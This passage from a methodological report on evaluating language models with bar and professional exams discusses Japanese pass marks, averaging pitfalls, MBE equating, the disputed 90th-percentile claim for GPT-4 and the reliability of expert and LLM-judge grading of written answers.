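| 2022 | 96 | 115.7 | 31.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 82% |
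| 2023 | 99 | 118.3 | 31.4 | 48.7 | 38.2 | 81% |
| 2024 | 93 | 112.1 | 28.1 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 79% |
| 2025 | 81 | 102.1 | 25.5 | 44.2 | 32.4 | 76% |
| 2026 | 99 | 118.1 | 28.8 | 50.4 | 38.9 | 80% |

Choi and colleagues give the range of pass marks for 2018–2023 as 96 to 108, but the 2020 mark was 93.

The examiners choose the pass mark after they have seen the results. According to the Ministry of Justice's minutes of the July 2024 meeting, 128 examiners heard a report on the marking, then deliberated and settled on 93. The minutes contain no formula. A separate committee then adopts the examiners' decision, as it did with the 2026 pass mark of 99, according to its August 2026 minutes.

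Neither the pass mark nor the average human score depends only on how hard a paper was. Pass marks tend to be lower when average scores are lower, which suggests that the examiners make some allowance for hard papers. But the pass mark was 12 points lower in 2022 than in 2018, and a larger share of examinees passed, even though the average scores were almost the same. The examinees also changed. The Ministry of Justice's long-run figures show their number falling from 5,238 in 2018 to 3,082 in 2022. From 2023, they also include people still studying at law school, 87% of whom passed the short-answer paper that year, compared with 74% of law-school graduates.

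To see how this affects an average, suppose two models take the six papers from 2018 to 2023 and meet every subject minimum. The example uses invented scores and real pass marks.

| Year | Pass mark | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 108 | 101, fail | 105, fail |
| 2019 | 108 | 101, fail | 106, fail |
| 2020 | 93 | 101, pass | 110, pass |
| 2021 | 99 | 101, pass | 97, fail |
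| 2022 | 96 | 101, pass | 101, pass |
| 2023 | 99 | 101, pass | 96, fail |
| Average | 100.5 | 101 | 102.5 |

Both models average above the mean pass mark, but the steady one fails twice and the uneven one, despite its higher average, fails four times. A model that scored 99 every year would average below the mean pass mark and still pass four of the six papers.

Raw scores can also misrank a model's results from different years. XLaw-JP-27B scored 129, 120 and 130 on the papers from 2024 to 2026. The 2025 score was the lowest, but the pass mark that year was only 81, so the model cleared it by 39 points, compared with 36 in 2024 and 31 in 2026. Its lead over the average examinee was also largest in 2025, at 18 points.

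Similarly, GPT-4's civil-law score in the Choi study fell from 54% in 2019 to 36% in 2020, but the human average also fell, from 77% to 58%, so the model was about 22 points behind in both years. With so few questions, the similar margins may be partly luck, but a harder exam in 2020 is a more likely explanation for the drop than a particular gap in GPT-4's knowledge.

### Subject minimums

The subject minimums stay the same however hard the exam is. In constitutional law, where the minimum is always 20 points, only 47 people fell short in 2020, about 1% of those marked. In 2025, 586 people did, or 15%. The examiners set a much lower required total that year, but anyone with 19 points in constitutional law still failed.

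An average can clear a minimum that the model usually misses. In the figures from Choi and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged just over 40% in civil law across five years, which would meet the minimum, but it reached 40% only in 2019 and 2022. (It would have failed all five papers anyway, because its totals were far too low.)

An average of yearly totals does not show whether a model failed a subject, even if it failed the same one every year. Human examinees rarely reach a passing total while failing a subject. The Ministry of Justice's full distribution for 2026 shows that 3,130 examinees reached the passing total of 99 points and 3,068 of them passed, so only 62 failed solely because they missed a subject minimum. Models' knowledge can be less even across subjects. For example, two runs of XLaw-JP-27B failed the 2025 paper only because of their constitutional law scores.

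### Three averages, two winners

A researcher can combine results from several years by taking the mean of the yearly percentages, dividing total correct answers by total items, or dividing total points earned by total points available. These methods can rank the same models differently.

In an invented example, one exam paper has 20 items and another has 40. On each paper, half the items are worth 2 points and half are worth 4, with no partial credit.

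| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, 2-point items right (of 10) | 7 | 6 |
| First paper, 4-point items right (of 10) | 9 | 4 |
| Second paper, 2-point items right (of 20) | 4 | 17 |
| Second paper, 4-point items right (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Mean of the yearly percentages | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Share of all items | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of all points | 58.9% | 54.4% |

The first paper had 20 items and the second had 40. Model A got 80% of the first and 40% of the second right, while Model B got 50% and 65%. A leads on the mean of the yearly percentages, 60% to 57.5%, because the short paper, on which A did well, counts as much as the long one. B leads on total items correct, with 36 of 60 to A's 32. A leads again on points because it got 21 of the 30 high-value items right and B got 13.

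Points are the right measure for judging whether a model would pass, although researchers still have to compare them with each year's pass mark separately. The share of items answered correctly is more sensible when point values have little to do with what the researcher wants to measure. The mean of yearly percentages makes sense if each year's exam is meant to represent a typical sitting.

For complete Japanese papers, the first two methods give nearly the same result because every paper in the Choi study had 76 or 77 items. The results can differ more when a team drops some items or splits them into statements, since one year may then contribute many more questions than another. Averaging across subjects can also mislead. GPT-4's three subject percentages in 2019 have a plain average of 41%, but it earned 43% of the total points because its best subject, civil law, carries the most points.

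### Old papers and new law

An answer key reflects the law in force on the day of the examination. In April 2022, Japan lowered the age of adulthood in its Civil Code from 20 to 18. If a 2019 question had described a 19-year-old buying a motorcycle on credit without a parent's consent, the correct answer would have been that the buyer could rescind the contract as a minor. Under the current code, the buyer is an adult and cannot rescind it on that ground. A model that applied the current code to the 2019 question would be marked wrong.

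A larger reform of the code's rules on contracts and other obligations took effect in April 2020, so a test set covering 2019 to 2023 mixes two versions of Japanese contract law. The reform may have contributed to the fall in the human civil-law average in 2020, but the published figures are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of harder questions.

Old US questions can also have outdated answers. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution confers no right to abortion, overruling decisions from 1973 and 1992. A question about abortion restrictions in the 1990s practice papers could therefore have an answer key that is now wrong.

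One option is to state the date in the prompt, for example with "Answer under Japanese law as it stood in May 2019". If the system can look up statutes, it also needs the version in force then, or the legal text will contradict the instruction. The other option is to have a lawyer check the old answer key against current law and correct or remove the affected items. This is more work, but it suits a team that wants to know whether a model can help with current law, because the dated prompt partly tests whether the model remembers rules that are no longer in force.

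Outdated answer keys lower a model's scores on older exams, while exposure to those exams in training may raise them. These errors can cancel out in a five-year average, so the result looks plausible despite both.

### What equating can fix

The US MBE instead uses equating. Replying to a critical report from a New York State Bar Association task force, NCBE (2023) describes equating as a statistical procedure that adjusts for possible differences in difficulty between examinations. In a 2015 article in The Bar Examiner, Mark Albanese, then NCBE's director of testing, called equating the most complex process behind MBE scores.

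The examiners repeat some questions from earlier sittings to compare the new group with earlier groups. Suppose this year's examinees answer 65% of the repeated questions correctly, just as last year's did. On the remaining questions they get 62%, while last year's group got 65% on theirs. The two groups seem equally able, so this year's new questions were probably harder, and the same number of correct answers should convert to a slightly higher scaled score than last year.

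The mean scaled score fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to The Bar Examiner. Because the scores are equated, a harder paper is not a good explanation for the fall. The 2026 group performed a little worse on the same scale. In Japan, where the average total rose from 102.1 to 118.1 between 2025 and 2026, nobody can say from the totals alone how much of the rise came from an easier paper and how much from better-prepared examinees. (A 16-point improvement in one year would be extraordinary, so most of it was probably the paper.)

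Equating does not show why the US group did worse. Ten jurisdictions had moved to the NextGen examination, but NCBE found that including or excluding them made almost no difference to past means. The estimated share of first-time examinees fell from 77% to 76%. Even if first-timers outscored repeaters by 20 points, that shift would lower the mean by only 0.2 points. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* quotes a Reuters report in which Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor, said it was too early to tell but expected people to blame generous exam accommodations at law schools and students' reliance on AI.

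The mean February score rose from 130.8 in 2025 to 131.2 in 2026. California used its own multiple-choice questions in February 2025, however, and NCBE (2026) warns that the state's absence from that year's figures somewhat limits the comparison. Equating keeps the meaning of a score steady, but the mean can still change because different people sit the examination.

A language model's percentage on an MBE practice paper lacks this protection. Raw percentages from two different papers are no more comparable than two Japanese totals, unless the team has the official conversion for each paper. Even then, the conversion reflects what human examinees found difficult. Unusually long fact patterns might make a paper harder for tired people but not for a model, whose scaled score would then be too high.

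### Ten years of patent questions

*Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer run of yearly scores from a professional examination outside the bar, the pre-examination for people who want to represent clients before the European Patent Office. Each examination paper has 20 questions with four true/false statements each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus received complete papers, including drawings. The table shows their accuracy in percent; there was no examination in 2020.

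| Model | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 83 | 65 | 68 | 68 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 61 | 63 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67 | 77 | 61 | 60 | 79 | 71 | 61 | 71 | 68 | 60 | 67.5 |

GPT-4o scores 2.5 points higher on average, but it leads by 13 points on the 2012 paper and trails by 11 on the 2016 paper, so a team that used only one of these papers could have reached either conclusion. With 80 statements per paper, chance alone would make the yearly gap vary by about this much. The average gap is only about one standard error, so the ten papers are not enough to show which model is better.

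GPT-4o averaged 81.5% on the two oldest exam papers and 62% on the two newest, a drop of nearly four standard errors. Choosing these papers after seeing the scores somewhat exaggerates the evidence for a decline, but the overall average of 70% still seems a poor guide to how GPT-4o would do on the next paper.

Easier early papers explain only part of the drop. On the legal questions, which make up half of each paper, the average across all the models that Khera and colleagues tested peaked at 77% in 2013, so that year was probably easy. But in 2012 the average was 59%, close to the lowest of any year, and GPT-4o still got 80% on the full paper. The models may also have been trained on the older papers.

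The study's conclusion also depends on averaging. Khera and colleagues write that no model could have fully passed, because accuracy never exceeded an average threshold of 90%. The highest overall accuracy was 82%, for OpenAI's o1. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an overall accuracy of 75%, got 93% on the legal questions from 2018. This doesn't show that it would have passed that year, since the other half of the paper also counts. Supporting a claim about passing requires checking each complete paper against that year's requirements.

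### What to report

A team that tests several years should publish each year's score beside that year's pass mark, along with the number of items, the number answered correctly and an interval for the score. For Japan, it should add the three subject scores and, where possible, the human averages. The 2021 entry for the invented uneven model might read: 41 of 77 items fully correct, 97 of 175 points, 95% interval roughly 77 to 117, pass mark 99, all subject minimums met.

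The interval matters here because the uneven model missed the 2021 pass mark by only two points. All six of its results are within 20 points of the pass mark, so none is a secure pass or failure. Reporting that the model passed two of six papers, and that any of the six results could have gone the other way, is much more useful than reporting that it averaged 102.5.

An average can still go at the end of the table if the team states how it weighted the years and which date's law it used for the answers.

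## Pass marks, scaled scores and percentiles: the GPT-4 case

GPT-4's bar-exam result, published at its launch in March 2023, became the best known for any language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Its score of 298 out of 400 was above every UBE pass mark then in use. The pass still stands, but the percentile is probably far too high. It seems to come from a chart of a February sitting, when most examinees have already failed at least once. Among first-time examinees, GPT-4 would probably have ranked near the 60th percentile.

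### How the points add up

The UBE has 400 points, 200 for the MBE and 200 for the written half. The halves generally have no separate minimums, so a strong MBE score can make up for weak essays. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark, and in 2023 these ranged from 260 to 273. The most common is 270. In NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026), 17 of the 35 jurisdictions using the UBE in July 2026 required 270, and none required more.

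The table shows how Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) arrived at total scores for GPT-4 and its predecessor, ChatGPT, in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*.

| Part | GPT-4: result | GPT-4: points | ChatGPT: result | ChatGPT: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (200 points) | 75.7% correct | 157 | 49.2% correct | 116 |
| Essays (120 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 | 3.0 out of 6 | 60 |
| Performance tasks (80 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 | 2.8 out of 6 | 37 |
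| Total (400 points) | | 297 | | 213 |

OpenAI's figure is 298, one point higher than the 297, which uses average accuracy over all runs. The difference is probably because OpenAI's figure reflects the best prompt and settings on the MBE.

MBE points are equated scaled scores, not percentages. If they were proportional to the percentage correct, GPT-4 would have 151 points and ChatGPT 98, so the conversion added 6 points for GPT-4 and 18 for ChatGPT. People outside NCBE have to approximate this conversion. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, used a chart from a test-preparation company that draws on NCBE data. He multiplied the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looked up the result. In his own test, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, or about 151 of 200 items, which becomes roughly 144 after the multiplication and 158 on the chart.

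The written points are less secure. Those in the table match a simple proportion: 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of 200 is 140. Real jurisdictions convert written grades differently. They put them on the MBE scale, so that the two halves have about the same average and spread. A conversion of this kind has the form

scaled written score = *M* + *S*(*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *r* is the examinee's raw written grade, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the raw written grades in the jurisdiction, and *M* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of its MBE scores.

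Suppose the MBE mean is 140 and the standard deviation is 17. If the average examinee also earned 4.2 on the written answers, GPT-4's 4.2 would convert to 140 points. If the average was 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same grade would convert to 157 and GPT-4's total would be 315. Determining which is closer would require human examinees' grades on the same questions from the same graders. The 140 is therefore a rough estimate even if the grades were fair. The graders also did not use the official marking guidelines.

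### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it means little unless the reader knows the group. NCBE did not publish percentiles for the UBE. OpenAI's report cites score distributions for several other exams, but none for the bar exam. Its partners at the legal-technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX centre ran that exam. In a footnote to their 2023 preprint, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. They described the chart as "generally available online" but did not name it.

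Martínez identified Illinois percentile charts as the likely source of GPT-4's reported percentile. Illinois published the charts for its own, similar examination until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, and UBE candidates used them to estimate where they stood.

| UBE score | February 2019 chart | July 2018 chart |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 73rd | 48th |
| 290 | 85th | 59th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th |
| 310 | 94th | 82nd |

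Interpolating between the charts' rows puts a score of 298 at about the 89th percentile in February and the 68th in July. The February percentile is close to the reported one, but neither OpenAI nor Katz and colleagues is known to have confirmed using that chart. The match is worse for GPT-3.5, whose score of 213 OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile, while the February chart puts it at about the 2nd. OpenAI may have taken its number from the preprint's footnote, which gives "below the 10th percentile".

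February examinees score lower because so many of them are retaking the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 examinees were repeaters. On the two charts, the median examinee scored about 264 in February, below the usual pass mark, and 282 in July.

Recent pass rates show that this pattern continues. NCBE reports that 59% of first-time examinees and 33% of repeaters passed in Illinois in February 2026, for an overall rate of 41%. If *f* is the share of first-timers, then 59*f* + 33(1 − *f*) = 41, so *f* is about 31% and repeaters made up about 69% of examinees. The same calculation for July 2026 gives about 15% repeaters.

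OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative because it reported the lower end of each range. This is sensible for an exam on which many people share the same grade. On the bar exam, however, the choice between two charts changed the percentile by about 21 points, so reporting the lower end of a range offered little protection against overstating the result.

### First-time examinees

The July chart also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July examinees nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-timers on the MBE. Martínez argued that GPT-4 should be compared with first-timers, so that people who failed are not counted again each time they retake the exam. No published chart covers first-timers alone, so he estimated their distribution in four steps.

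1. NCBE data give first-timers a mean MBE score of 143.8. Because jurisdictions scale the written half to the MBE, he assumed the same mean there, which makes the mean total 287.6.
2. For each half, he took the standard deviation from NCBE's published distribution of July MBE scores, which covers repeaters as well.
3. For the total, he inferred the standard deviation from New York, which has the most examinees. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who fail shows how many standard deviations the pass mark is below the mean. Call this number *z*, which is negative here. The standard deviation is then σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark and μ is the mean.
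4. He generated bell curves with these means and standard deviations and counted the share of scores below GPT-4's.

His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 for total scores. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean. If total scores are normally distributed, about 62% fall below 298.

| Comparison group | Total | MBE | Written half |
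|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time examinees who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The New York step looks fragile because it combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, but changing the standard deviation has little effect on GPT-4's percentile, since its score of 298 is close to the mean. A standard deviation of 35 corresponds to a first-time pass rate of about 73% at New York's pass mark of 266. According to NCBE, the state's first-time rate was 78% in July 2025. With the same mean, that rate would imply a standard deviation of 28, which would raise GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile to the 64th. A standard deviation of 45 would put it at the 59th.

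An error in the mean would matter more. If first-timers averaged five points less in total, GPT-4 would be at the 67th percentile, and if they averaged five points more, it would be at the 56th. But the figure of 143.8 fits other data. If 23% of July examinees average 16 points below that, the mean for everyone should be about 140.1. Quimbee, a bar-preparation company, reports a mean of 140.3 for July 2022.

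The Illinois chart also supports the estimate. If repeaters average 32 points below first-timers on the whole exam, twice their gap on the MBE, and their scores have the same spread, GPT-4 would beat about 62% of first-timers and 89% of repeaters, or 68% of all July examinees. The July 2018 chart also gives 68%, although Martínez did not take his mean or standard deviation from it.

One assumption is unrealistic. His standard deviation for the total is almost exactly twice the figure of about 18 for each half, which would require a nearly perfect correlation between examinees' MBE and written scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the total would be about 33, but GPT-4 would still be at about the 62nd percentile.

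### People who passed

Martínez also compared GPT-4 with what he called qualified attorneys, meaning the part of his first-timer curve at or above 270. If *F*(*x*) is the share of first-timers who score below *x*, the percentile among those who passed is

(*F*(298) − *F*(270)) / (1 − *F*(270)).

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* gives two different percentiles for GPT-4 among test-takers who passed. In the journal version, the abstract and discussion give the 48th percentile, while the results section and its table give the 45th. The copy on the Institute for Law & AI website has the same discrepancy. The formula supports the lower figure. With a mean of 287.6 and a standard deviation of 35, *F*(298) is 0.617 and *F*(270) is 0.308, which gives 0.45. A score of 300 would give 0.48, and the paper's conversion table lists 300 at the 48th percentile. The abstract's figure probably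 comes from rounding 298 to 300.

Small changes in the definition of the group matter as much as this discrepancy. With New York's pass mark of 266 instead of 270, GPT-4 would be at about the 48th percentile, and with a pass mark of 260, at about the 51st. The group also leaves out lawyers who passed on a later attempt. They probably have lower scores on average, so including them would raise GPT-4's percentile slightly. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 scored about as well as a typical person who passes.

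The 15th percentile for the written half is much weaker evidence. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half the pass mark of 270, although some people pass with less than that because their MBE score makes up the difference. He acknowledged that this cutoff was implausible and expected the errors on the two halves to balance out. But if the halves have a correlation of 0.7, both of GPT-4's percentiles among first-timers who passed would rise, from the 15th to about the 20th on the written half and from the 69th to the 70th on the MBE.

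The written percentiles also depend entirely on the 140 points. Martínez calculated that a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-timers. In the invented jurisdiction above, where the same grade converts to 157 points, GPT-4 would be at about the 77th percentile. Its written percentile is close to unknown until someone has its answers graded and scaled alongside human answers.

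OpenAI's own results also gave some reason to doubt that GPT-4 wrote better than most candidates. It scored at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and between the 8th and 22nd on an English literature exam. GPT-3.5 got the same grades as GPT-4 on both tests. These tests reward different skills from a legal essay, so they are only weak evidence of how well GPT-4 writes one.

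The best comparison group depends on what the reader wants to know. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time examinees, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Neither group makes the percentile a good measure of legal skill, because bar candidates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark and many may not try to.

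### The pass, the replication and the replies

Martínez did not overturn GPT-4's pass. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark. It would have failed there only if its written half had earned fewer than 112 points instead of 140. Under the simple proportion, that is an average grade below 3.4 out of 6, compared with the 4.2 the graders gave. Martínez agreed that the essay scores would have to be wildly inaccurate to change the result.

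He also confirmed the multiple-choice score. He bought the same official questions, used the same two prompts, and ran GPT-4 50 times, compared with 18 runs in the original study. Average accuracy was 75.6%, with a 95% interval from 74.7% to 76.4%, and the original figure was 75.7%. (Two new prompts, one much barer and one with worked examples, gave scaled scores of about 150 and 164.)

That interval covers only the variation between runs on one exam paper. A different set of 200 questions could easily move GPT-4's accuracy by six percentage points in either direction, or about ten scaled points. A total between 288 and 308 would still pass everywhere, but it could fall anywhere from the 50th to the 72nd percentile of first-time takers. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is therefore larger than most of the errors that Martínez's assumptions could cause.

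Martínez posted a preprint in May 2023, two months after OpenAI's announcement. The version that Katz and colleagues published in April 2024 cites it and keeps the score of 297 and the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. They wrote that they could not replicate NCBE's grading process and had tried to mark the essays somewhat conservatively. This is a reasonable defence of the pass, their main claim, but it does not support the 90th-percentile claim. OpenAI declined to comment on the findings, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*.

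The original percentile had already spread widely, including in the headline of ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* lists GPT-4's score of 298 and states that it puts the model ahead of 90% of the humans who have taken the test. The evidence never supported a claim that broad, because even the February chart covers only one sitting in one state.

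### The new 500–750 scale

The NextGen UBE, which is replacing the exam GPT-4 took, uses a score scale of 500 to 750, and NCBE warns against comparing scores across the two exams.

NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) recommends a pass mark of 610–620, which it aligns with 260–270 on the old scale. Missouri accordingly moved its pass mark from 260 to 610, and Maryland from 266 to 616. The evidence in NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) includes data from a 2024 prototype exam and a concordance study, which statistically matches scores on two different tests.

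This link does not convert GPT-4's 298 to the new scale. Extending the match between 260–270 and 610–620 point for point would give 648. Placing 298 proportionally as far along the new scale as it was on the old would give 686, but that method would also turn the old pass mark of 270 into 669, far above the recommended range. The two exams also test somewhat different things. According to NKU Chase College of Law's *Legacy UBE vs. NextGen UBE*, the new exam assesses skills such as client counselling and negotiation, and includes sets of questions that simulate legal work.

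The new exam also has no separate multiple-choice and written scores, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*. A team that tests a model only on the multiple-choice questions therefore can't compare its result with official human scores for that part, as it could with the MBE. But NCBE now gives examinees "percent-below" information, which compares their performance with that of others. OpenAI did not have this information for the UBE in 2023.

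## Grading written answers: experts, examiners and LLM judges

Multiple-choice items have an answer key, but two competent lawyers can give the same essay quite different marks, so a model's essay score depends partly on the grader. Published scores vary widely. Japanese law academics gave three models an average of 25.6 out of 100 on questions from the written bar examination. In Brazil, another language model did the marking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 papers.

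Graders can differ in how strict they are and in what they reward. A grader who takes ten points off every answer changes which models pass but not how they rank, while one who rewards fluent prose more than correct citations can also change the ranking.

### GPT-4's essays

GPT-4's total of 298 on the UBE includes 140 points for written answers. Katz and colleagues gave the model the six essay questions and two performance tasks from the July 2022 examination. The essays covered evidence, contracts, corporations, trusts, civil procedure and real property. Each performance task required a memo, one on a choice-of-law question in a family matter and the other on criminal law and legal ethics. Trained lawyers on the team compared GPT-4's answers with good examinee answers that Maryland publishes, and gave an average grade of 4.2 out of 6.

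Martínez objected that official graders work very differently from Katz and colleagues. NCBE gives official graders a sheet for each question that sets out the issues and the intended analysis, and for essays it adds guidelines on assigning grades. The graders also receive standard training. Before they start, all the graders in a jurisdiction mark the same 30 practice essays blind, first ranking and then scoring them, so that they use the scale in the same way. Katz and colleagues reported no marking guide, no training in bar grading and no practice round of this kind, and their grading was not blind at first.

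The Maryland answers are a weak substitute for a marking guide because the state does not publish their scores. Its examiners describe them as successful answers by people who passed, neither average nor necessarily perfect. A grader who judges GPT-4's essay about as good as one of these still has to guess whether it deserves a 4, a 5 or a 6.

Katz and colleagues checked their own marking by giving blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose scores matched or exceeded theirs. This makes favouritism unlikely, but it doesn't show that the scores fit the official scale, because the independent lawyers probably had no marking guide or practice round either.

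GPT-4 would have failed at the most common pass mark if its average grade had been below 3.4. Graders who were one grade too generous on every answer would therefore have changed the result at that mark, but there is no evidence of an error this large.

### Seven Japanese academics

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law academics mark answers to 21 questions from the 2021–2023 written papers, one from each of the seven compulsory subjects each year. Each question describes a long set of facts, such as a failed sale of matsutake mushrooms, and asks whether a claim is justified and why.

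GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answered every question under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample questions and answers from earlier years, and with those samples plus the relevant statutes. Seven academics from one Japanese law faculty marked the resulting 189 answers, each taking a single subject. They followed the general approach of the official examination, in which a score of 75 or more is excellent, 58–74 good, 42–57 adequate and anything lower poor.

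| Model and materials | Average | Constitutional law | Civil law | Good | Adequate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, question only | 29.8 | 51.3 | 10.7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| o3, with samples | 29.4 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| o3, with samples and statutes | 30.5 | 50.7 | 18.3 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 16.2 | 17.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-4o, with samples | 16.8 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
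| GPT-4o, with samples and statutes | 17.6 | 25.0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus, question only | 22.3 | 20.7 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with samples | 30.4 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with samples and statutes | 37.1 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

No answer was excellent. According to Choi and colleagues, a score below 25% means automatic failure in the real examination. Even Claude 3 Opus, when given the statutes, averaged well below 25% in civil law.

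Over all nine rows, the models averaged about 37 in constitutional law and 9 in civil law. They may know less civil law, the civil-law questions may have been harder, or the civil-law academic may have been stricter. Because each subject had only one grader, the marks are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Models also tended to do best in constitutional law on the true/false statements that Cao and colleagues used. A program marked those answers, so differences in grader strictness may not explain the whole gap.

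Comparisons between models are safer because the same person marked every model's answers in a given subject. Given the same statutes, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4o in all seven subjects but o3 in only five, so its lead over o3 is less certain.

The statutes gave the models more help than a code book would. One of the researchers, with legal training, selected the relevant articles using published answers, so the list gives clues about which issues to discuss, and spotting those issues is a large part of the task.

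The academics commented on 104 answers. Among these, they criticized fragmentary bullet points in 28% of the answers written from the question alone and about 6% of those written with samples. They criticized weak application of the law to the facts in 36% of the answers written without samples and about 30% of those written with them. The samples seem to have improved the form of the answers more than the legal reasoning.

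A law-school graduate then checked every law and precedent that the answers mentioned. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the answer misquoted the source. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%).

These rates probably describe o3 more than the other two models, because o3 made 60% of all the mentions and 80% of the false ones, an average of almost nine false mentions per answer. GPT-4o had a much lower rate, but it also cited far fewer sources. Only seven of the academics' optional comments are about invented sources in o3's answers, so someone who reads only the marks and comments could easily miss how common invented sources were.

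The low marks are good evidence that these three models wrote poor answers by the academics' standards, but weaker evidence that the models would have ranked far below human candidates, because the academics marked no human scripts. The models were also old by the time the study appeared in April 2026. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, and o3, the newest, from April 2025.

### Language models as graders

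Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades written answers. In Brazil, Pires and colleagues paid $50–55 to have OpenAI's o1 mark one model's answers to 105 questions. Their test, OAB-Bench, covers the written second phase of the examination. (OABench, with its 98% for Gemini 3 Flash, is a separate study of the first.)

As the judge, o1 received the question, the official model answer and the official table of points for each answer. It went through the table item by item and added up the points. These tables are very detailed. In one criminal-law question, a candidate earns 0.35 points for stating that a convicted person's death ends the punishment, 0.20 for naming the principle behind this and 0.10 for citing a correct article.

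Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 out of 10 and reached the pass mark of 6 on all 21 papers. GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 averaged 6.55 and passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.21 and passed five. Between 20% and 45% of human candidates pass the examination.

To check the judge, Pires and colleagues transcribed three handwritten scripts that successful candidates had posted online with their official marks.

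| Human script | Official mark | o1's mark | Average error per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 | 0.04 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 | 0.28 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 | 0.24 |

Even an average error as small as 0.28 points per question (last column) can add up to 1.4 points over a five-question script. That happened in civil law, where o1 turned a narrow pass into a comfortable one. In labour law, the totals matched because the judge gave 0.6 points too many across three answers and 0.6 too few on another.

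If o1's marks were 1.4 points too high on every paper, correcting them would reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passes from 21 papers to 16, and GPT-4o's from 18 to 9. One script is not enough to show that o1 is that generous. But all three scripts were passes, as Pires and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody has shown that o1 would fail a script that human examiners failed, and results about passing need that check.

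Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) checked the LLM judge for *GreekBarBench* on many more answers. The benchmark has 310 questions from the Greek bar examination, which lets candidates consult the legal codes. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must work out who is liable. A full answer holds the assistant liable for her own negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code and the dermatologist liable as her employer under Article 922.

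Official graders give each answer a single mark out of 10, without explicit guidelines. The researchers instead had the LLM judge give separate marks for facts, cited articles and analysis, and averaged them. Lawyers highlighted the passages in the reference answer that mattered for each mark, so that the judge could check whether a model's answer covered them. The models had an advantage over human candidates, because their prompts included the chapters containing all the articles needed for the case.

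Two licensed Greek lawyers marked answers from five models on 87 questions. Chlapanis and colleagues compared their marks with the judges' using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

SPA = average over all pairs of models of (1 − |*p<sub>h</sub>* − *p<sub>m</sub>*|).

For each pair, *p<sub>h</sub>* estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the first model's in the lawyers' marks, and *p<sub>m</sub>* does the same for the judge's marks. A program calculates both by randomly reassigning marks between the two models 1,000 times and counting how often the lead is at least as large as the observed one. If *p<sub>h</sub>* is 0.02 and *p<sub>m</sub>* is 0.30, the lawyers' marks give much stronger evidence for the order than the judge's marks do, and the pair contributes 0.72.

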